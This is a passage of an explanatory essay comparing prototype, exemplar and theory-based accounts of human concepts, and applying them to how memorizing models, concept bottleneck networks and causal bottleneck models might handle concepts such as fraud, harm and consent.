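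Small transformers trained on artificial data compared examples when the information was in the prompt, but followed a rule when they had learned the information in training. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule even when the examples were in the prompt, whereas one with 1 billion hardly did. Current models are much more capable than those of 2022, so they may well rely more on rules, but this experiment can't show that.

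If a model only compares examples, deleting one labelled email from the prompt mainly affects its answers for emails that closely resemble the deleted one. If the model has inferred a rule, the deletion may change nothing, or it may lead the model to infer a different rule and change its answers for many unrelated emails.

### Memorizers that seem to learn abstractions first

Jian and Manning reported in 2026 that during training, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, began to distinguish some classes of verbs before it distinguished the verbs within each class. For example, it separated "give" and "sell" from "go" and "walk" before it separated "give" from "sell". They took this as a sign that the model learns abstractions first.

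Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner without abstractions can produce the same order. They simulated 71 verbs in two classes. The learner kept separate counts of the words that followed each verb and never used one verb's counts for another. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it estimated the chance of a word following a verb as:

estimate = (times the word has followed the verb + k) / (words seen after the verb + 1,000 × k)

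The constant k controls how much each observation changes the estimates. Before any observations, every word has a chance of 0.001. Seeing a word once raises its estimate to about 0.5 if k is 0.001, but only to about 0.002 if k is 1.

When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98 percent of the simulations. When k was 1, differences between the classes appeared first in 70 percent and individual differences in 17 percent. The two tests cause this reversal. Verbs pass the class test if they are closer to their own class than to the other, however small the difference. The test for individual verbs requires differences of a certain size, which a slowly changing learner takes longer to reach.

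Smith and Minda's students posed a similar problem, because an exemplar model could also imitate their early answers. Houghton and Kapatsinski show with artificial data that this order of learning can't settle whether GPT-2 has abstractions, though some other test of behaviour might. They also doubt that a network always keeps its knowledge of a verb separate from its knowledge of the verb's class. What a model learns about "give" includes the features that "give" shares with "sell", so the same internal numbers may represent both the verb and its class.

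Looking inside a model may help when its behaviour doesn't show whether it is memorizing or generalizing. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies separate circuits for each. The generalizing circuits work out the statistics of a sequence from the prompt alone, so they can handle kinds of data that were not in the training set. The memorizing circuits need fewer examples when the sequence comes from a familiar source. On familiar data with enough examples, both can predict equally well, so testing a model only on such data may not reveal which kind it is using.

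## Concepts that depend on knowledge and purpose

Prototype and exemplar models both assume that people sort things by similarity. For many concepts, similarity doesn't seem to be enough, because people also use what they know about where a thing came from or what it is for.

### A coin, a pizza and a raccoon

In 1989, Lance Rips described objects to people by their size alone. One was a round object three inches across, halfway between a US quarter (about one inch) and people's estimate of the smallest pizza (about five inches). Some people said which of the two it was, and others said which it was more similar to. Thibaut and Dupont (1997), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, report that 63 percent put the object in the category whose size varies, such as pizza, but 69 percent found it more similar to the category with a fixed size, such as quarters. People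 probably categorized it as a pizza because the law sets the size of a quarter, so a three-inch disc can't be one.

Neither similarity model predicts this in its standard form. The object is two inches from every remembered quarter and at least two inches from every pizza, so an exemplar model with equal numbers of each favours the quarter. The average pizza is even further away, so a prototype model also favours the quarter. Shifting attention between dimensions doesn't help, because the description has only one.

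A model could instead measure distance against how much each category varies. If pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3, the object is three standard deviations from the average pizza. If quarters have a standard deviation of a hundredth of an inch, it is 200 standard deviations from the average quarter. Hampton lists neglect of this variation among the criticisms of prototype theory, but would rather update the theory than discard it. People can learn how little coins vary by handling them, so the result doesn't prove that they were thinking about the law.

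The result is also less robust than it first looked. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994, 67 percent still chose the variable category, but the similarity judgements split evenly. In another condition, where the description included a typical feature of the fixed-size category, such as the silver colour of a quarter, 77 percent chose that category and 74 percent found the object more similar to it. A silver disc three inches wide is still too large to be a quarter, so the people who chose the fixed-size category can't have been applying a strict rule about size.

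Thibaut and Dupont tested the contrast with 22 students and unfamiliar shapes. Every shape had four legs, grouped as one and three in category A and as two and two in category B. Six of the ten shapes in A had a striking mushroom-shaped top, and six in B had an angular one. The students then saw new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the top of the other. Ten of the 11 students in one group sorted these by the legs but judged similarity by the top. Only two of 11 did so in the other group, whose training had included one shape per category with the other category's top.

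Thibaut and Dupont conclude that people use the same process for both judgements but apply it to different features. Attention weights can express this. Suppose a student compares a shape that has A's legs and B's top with a typical member of each category:

odds of A = e^(c × (weight of legs − weight of top))

When the sensitivity, c, is 5, the chance of answering A is 98 percent if the legs get 90 percent of the attention and 12 percent if they get 30 percent.

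The source of the weights is harder to explain when nobody has given any feedback. Goldstone and colleagues describe a story, used in studies by Rips and by Frank Keil, in which scientists discover that an animal that looks exactly like a raccoon has a skunk's internal organs, skunk parents and skunk offspring. People often decide that it is a skunk. Rips, Smith and Medin (2012), in *Concepts and Categories*, cite Keil's finding that by the first or second year of school, children know that cosmetic surgery doesn't turn one kind of animal into another. A similarity model can give these answers if ancestry is one of its dimensions and gets nearly all the weight. But people had presumably never practised on skunks that look like raccoons, so they must have had some other reason to give ancestry the most weight.

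### Which similarities count

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity alone is never enough to explain how people categorize. Any two things have endless properties in common. A crow and a refrigerator, for example, both weigh less than a tonne, less than two tonnes, and so on. A model can count shared features only after somebody has decided which ones to count. Murphy and Medin proposed that people decide using intuitive theories about what causes what. Someone who believes that birds have wings and light bodies because they fly has a reason to group those features together.

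On this view, categorizing is more like explaining than matching, much as a doctor looks for the disease that accounts for a patient's symptoms. Psychiatry provides some evidence for this. Hampton notes that the 1994 American diagnostic manual defined disorders like prototypes, so a patient qualified by having a certain number of the listed symptoms. Rips and colleagues report that clinicians nevertheless gave more weight to symptoms central to their own causal picture of the disorder. Clinicians may therefore judge two patients differently even if both have the same number of listed symptoms.

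*The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity* reports that knowing how features cause one another affected people's categorization much more than their similarity judgements. This suggests that causal knowledge does more than make some things seem more similar, so similarity alone would not explain the category.

Linda Smith, in *Emerging Ideas About Categories*, objects that supporters of the theory view don't agree on what an intuitive theory is, and that the view doesn't explain how anyone recognizes a bird on sight. Many of its experiments use bizarre stories because members of a category are usually alike both inside and out in ordinary life. Smith also thinks the dispute between the theory and similarity views may be impossible to settle. Theory supporters accept general learning by similarity and add something to it, so each time a similarity model explains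 one of their findings, they can look for another that it doesn't explain.

Keil's later work, which Smith discusses, found that people's causal knowledge is patchy and that they overestimate it. But people may not need much causal knowledge. Some psychologists suggest that people merely assume that something hidden makes a thing what it is, without knowing what. In one study that Rips and colleagues cite, people learned artificial categories whose members had no single feature in common, and still believed that each category had a defining property.

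### Categories made for a purpose

Lawrence Barsalou studied categories people create to serve a goal, such as "things to save from a burning house". Goldstone and colleagues point out that even children and jewellery become similar in this category. Someone who had never thought about fires could not find the category by looking for clusters of similar objects.

The best member of such a category may be far from the average. An ideal thing to save is irreplaceable and easy to carry, and most things that people rescue probably fall short of that. Hampton reports that Barsalou found ideals matter to some extent in ordinary categories too. People's ratings of how typical a bird or a fruit was depended on its resemblance to other members, how often they encountered it as a member of the category, and how well it served a goal.

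Purpose can affect typicality without affecting membership. Caplan and Barr suggest that a penguin, a poor example of a bird in Montreal, might be a good one in the Antarctic, though it is clearly a bird in both places. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes a stronger claim to Wittgenstein, whose remarks on games inspired the idea of family resemblance. On its reading, he meant that people impose a definition that suits their goals whenever they use the word "game", not that enough shared features make something a game.

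People also give graded typicality ratings for categories in which membership doesn't depend on similarity. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman asked people to rate how good an example of its category an item was, and included categories with exact definitions. People graded odd numbers as willingly as fruit. A whole number is odd if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder, and no odd number meets that condition better than another. Graded ratings therefore don't show that a category lacks a definition, or that people don't know it.

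Hampton accepts this and looks for evidence beyond ratings. In one experiment, people had to decide quickly whether words named birds. Hampton compared typical birds, such as doves, with atypical ones, such as ostriches, that were equally familiar and came to mind equally often. People were slower on the atypical birds, and the gap widened when the non-birds included near misses, such as bats. The near misses did not change a separate gap between birds that come to mind easily and birds that don't. So resemblance seems to affect how people recognize birds, which is hard to say of odd numbers. Exemplar models predict the same result, however, so it supports similarity in general rather than prototypes in particular.

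### Pet birds and smoky apples

People can understand a phrase such as "pet bird" the first time they hear it, presumably by combining what they know about pets and birds. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1981 that prototype theory cannot explain how. The natural way to combine degrees of membership at the time was fuzzy logic, in which a thing's membership in "A and B" is the lower of its memberships in A and in B. If a parakeet scores 0.7 as a pet and 0.6 as a bird, it should score 0.6 as a pet bird. But Rips and colleagues note that a parakeet is a superb example of a pet bird, a less typical pet, and an even less typical bird.

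In later models, the first word changes the prototype of the second. In "white vegetable", for example, "white" replaces the usual colour and makes colour count for more. That works for simple phrases, but the same word can have different effects in different phrases. Goldstone and colleagues note that people find grey hair more similar to white hair than to black, but grey clouds more similar to black clouds than to white. Some phrases also suggest properties that neither word suggests alone. Rips and colleagues expect smoky apples to taste bad, although many apples and many smoked foods taste good. They suggest that people imagine how an apple could become smoky, perhaps in a kitchen fire, and work out the taste from that.

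Hampton uses this problem to defend the view that people combine concepts by blending typical examples, because people don't combine concepts logically either. They say that chess is a sport that is a game, but also that it is not a sport. They think "all ravens are black" is more likely to be true than "all jungle ravens are black", although the first statement implies the second. These mistakes would be odd if people combined definitions, but they are expected if people blend the typical raven with the typical jungle animal. Blending still doesn't explain the smoky apple example, which seems to require knowledge about fires.

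### Several kinds of concept at once

Perhaps no single account covers all this. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that people usually have several kinds of concept for the same category. Someone's knowledge of dogs might include a prototype, memories of particular dogs, and a theory of why dogs behave as they do. Machery thinks these have so little in common that psychologists should stop looking for one theory of concepts. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, also accept several types of structure, but they treat the concept itself as a simple mental symbol linked to all of them.

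Murphy has questioned whether exemplar theory is a theory of concepts or only of how people sort individual items in experiments. Hampton similarly points out that people can judge whether ravens are black, or whether whales are mammals, without any particular animal in front of them, and that exemplar models barely address whole kinds. The models' success with coloured shapes and photographs of rocks may therefore reveal little about a concept such as fraud, which people can discuss and define in general terms.

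If people have several kinds of concept for one category, the same person may use different ones at different times. Someone skimming a hundred emails might judge each by how fraudulent it looks, but if a colleague questions one of those decisions, they might think about who is deceiving whom.

### Fraud, harm and consent

In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton recalls serving on a jury and learning the legal definition of receiving stolen goods. The accused must have had property that somebody had stolen, and must have known it was stolen. If two people buy identical stolen bicycles from the same seller, only a buyer who knew the bicycle was stolen is guilty.

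A concept bottleneck model can represent this definition exactly. If each of the three concepts has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2.5, a case counts as guilty only if all three are present. But training may not find those weights. Suppose everyone in the training cases who had stolen goods also knew that they were stolen. Weights of 1, 1 and 0 with a threshold of 1.5 then fit the cases just as well. The model would count a buyer who didn't know the goods were stolen as guilty, and changing "knew it was stolen" from yes to no would have no effect on its answer. A person could at least find the problem beforehand by reading the weights.

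A more basic limit is that the concept predictor can't distinguish cases whose inputs are identical. Suppose a supplier's email asks a company to pay future invoices into a new account. A thief who has broken into the supplier's email could send exactly the same words. Whether the request is genuine depends on who sent it, which a system can't determine from the text alone. If nine in ten such requests are genuine, the system can be right 90 percent of the time by calling them all genuine, but it will miss every fraud. If fraud becomes more common and only four in ten requests are genuine, the same approach is right only 40 percent of the time. A current language model has a lot of information about fraud, but it can't use that alone to separate identical messages. It could do better if it also checked the supplier's records.

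An employee can phone the supplier to check whether it sent the email. In a concept bottleneck model, the employee could then enter the answer if the designers had included a concept such as "the supplier sent this" and training had given it enough weight to override the other concepts. Many of the concepts in Bogani and colleagues' email study, such as "time pressure", describe the message itself, so changing one would be an awkward way to tell the model that the sender is an impostor.

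A prototype network has no way to represent the result of the phone call. It could show that a phrase in the new message resembles one from an earlier fraud, but the same would be true of the genuine request. If the employee deletes that reference phrase, the network may miss real frauds that contain it. Pictures of harm raise the same problem. A surgeon's incision can look much like a knife wound, and neither picture shows whether the person agreed to be cut.

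Someone can add examples of a new kind of fraud to an exemplar-based system, but the stored labels don't record why each example was labeled that way. For example, a company might store thousands of forms on which a ticked box meant that the customer had consented, and later start ticking the box in advance. The new forms look like the old ones, so the system will keep treating them as consent. Adding a few correctly labeled forms won't fix this unless the system also records who ticked the box and gives that fact a lot of weight.

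The rules can change as well as the cases. Hampton points out that social rules need updating when someone invents something nobody foresaw, such as electric scooters on city streets. After an update, a system with stored cases will keep applying the old rule until someone relabels them, whereas a person who understands the reason for the change can apply the new rule to a new case straight away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes a similar complaint that, under prototype theory, concepts adjust passively to whatever comes along and people have little chance to revise them on purpose.

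All three systems could do well on ordinary cases, where the visible cues match the hidden facts. A supervisor who sees this may reasonably conclude that the systems' concepts of "fraud" or "consent" are the same as people's, and so expect the systems to do well even when the cues and the facts don't match.

### Adding causes to the bottleneck

Some newer concept bottleneck models link their concepts to one another, which brings them closer to the theory view. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that arranges its concepts in a graph of causes and effects. When a person corrects a cause, the model recalculates everything that depends on it.

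This could help with the brain tumour model, where correcting only some of the concepts left the values inconsistent. Suppose a tumour was 20 millimetres wide at the last scan and a doctor corrects its recorded current width from 30 to 22. Its recorded growth should then change from 50 to 10 percent, and a warning for growth above 25 percent should switch off. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the doctor would have to make all three changes by hand.

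Other designs handle the links between concepts differently. The model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) allows two kinds of correction, one that affects only the answer and one that also affects related concepts. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) converts the causal graph into a form that can be used to calculate a correction's effects exactly, whereas earlier models trained networks to approximate them. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) presents a network that doesn't need a hand-specified causal model.

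Even an exact calculation can give wrong results if the graph is inaccurate. When the true graph isn't available, the tests in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* use one generated by the researchers' software. A supervisor also has to know what is in the graph to predict how a correction will spread, and Keil's findings suggest that people's own causal beliefs may be a poor guide.

Causal models can also mishandle corrections. In these models, setting a value usually represents an action, which changes effects but not causes. But someone who corrects a concept is normally reporting a fact, and facts about effects are evidence about their causes. Suppose thieves control 2 percent of the email accounts that write to a company. Thieves ask for a change of bank details in 90 percent of cases, and genuine senders do so in 5 percent. If an employee reports that a message asks for such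 a change, the chance that a thief sent it should rise from 2 to about 27 percent. If the model treats the report as an action, the chance stays at 2 percent, although the employee would probably expect it to rise.

Few studies seem to have tested directly whether any of these systems can handle concepts like fraud, harm or consent when circumstances change. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports encouraging results, since its models needed fewer corrections than others to predict concepts further down the graph accurately. But, as in most such tests, a program made the corrections rather than a person.

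Researchers could test this more directly by training all three kinds of system on messages in which urgency and deception nearly always go together, then giving them honest urgent requests and calm fraudulent ones. People would predict each system's answer, see it, and then correct one fact, such as who sent the message. If the systems have learned only the surface cues, people should predict their answers well on messages that fit the training pattern and badly on those that break it, and correcting the sender should rarely change the answer.
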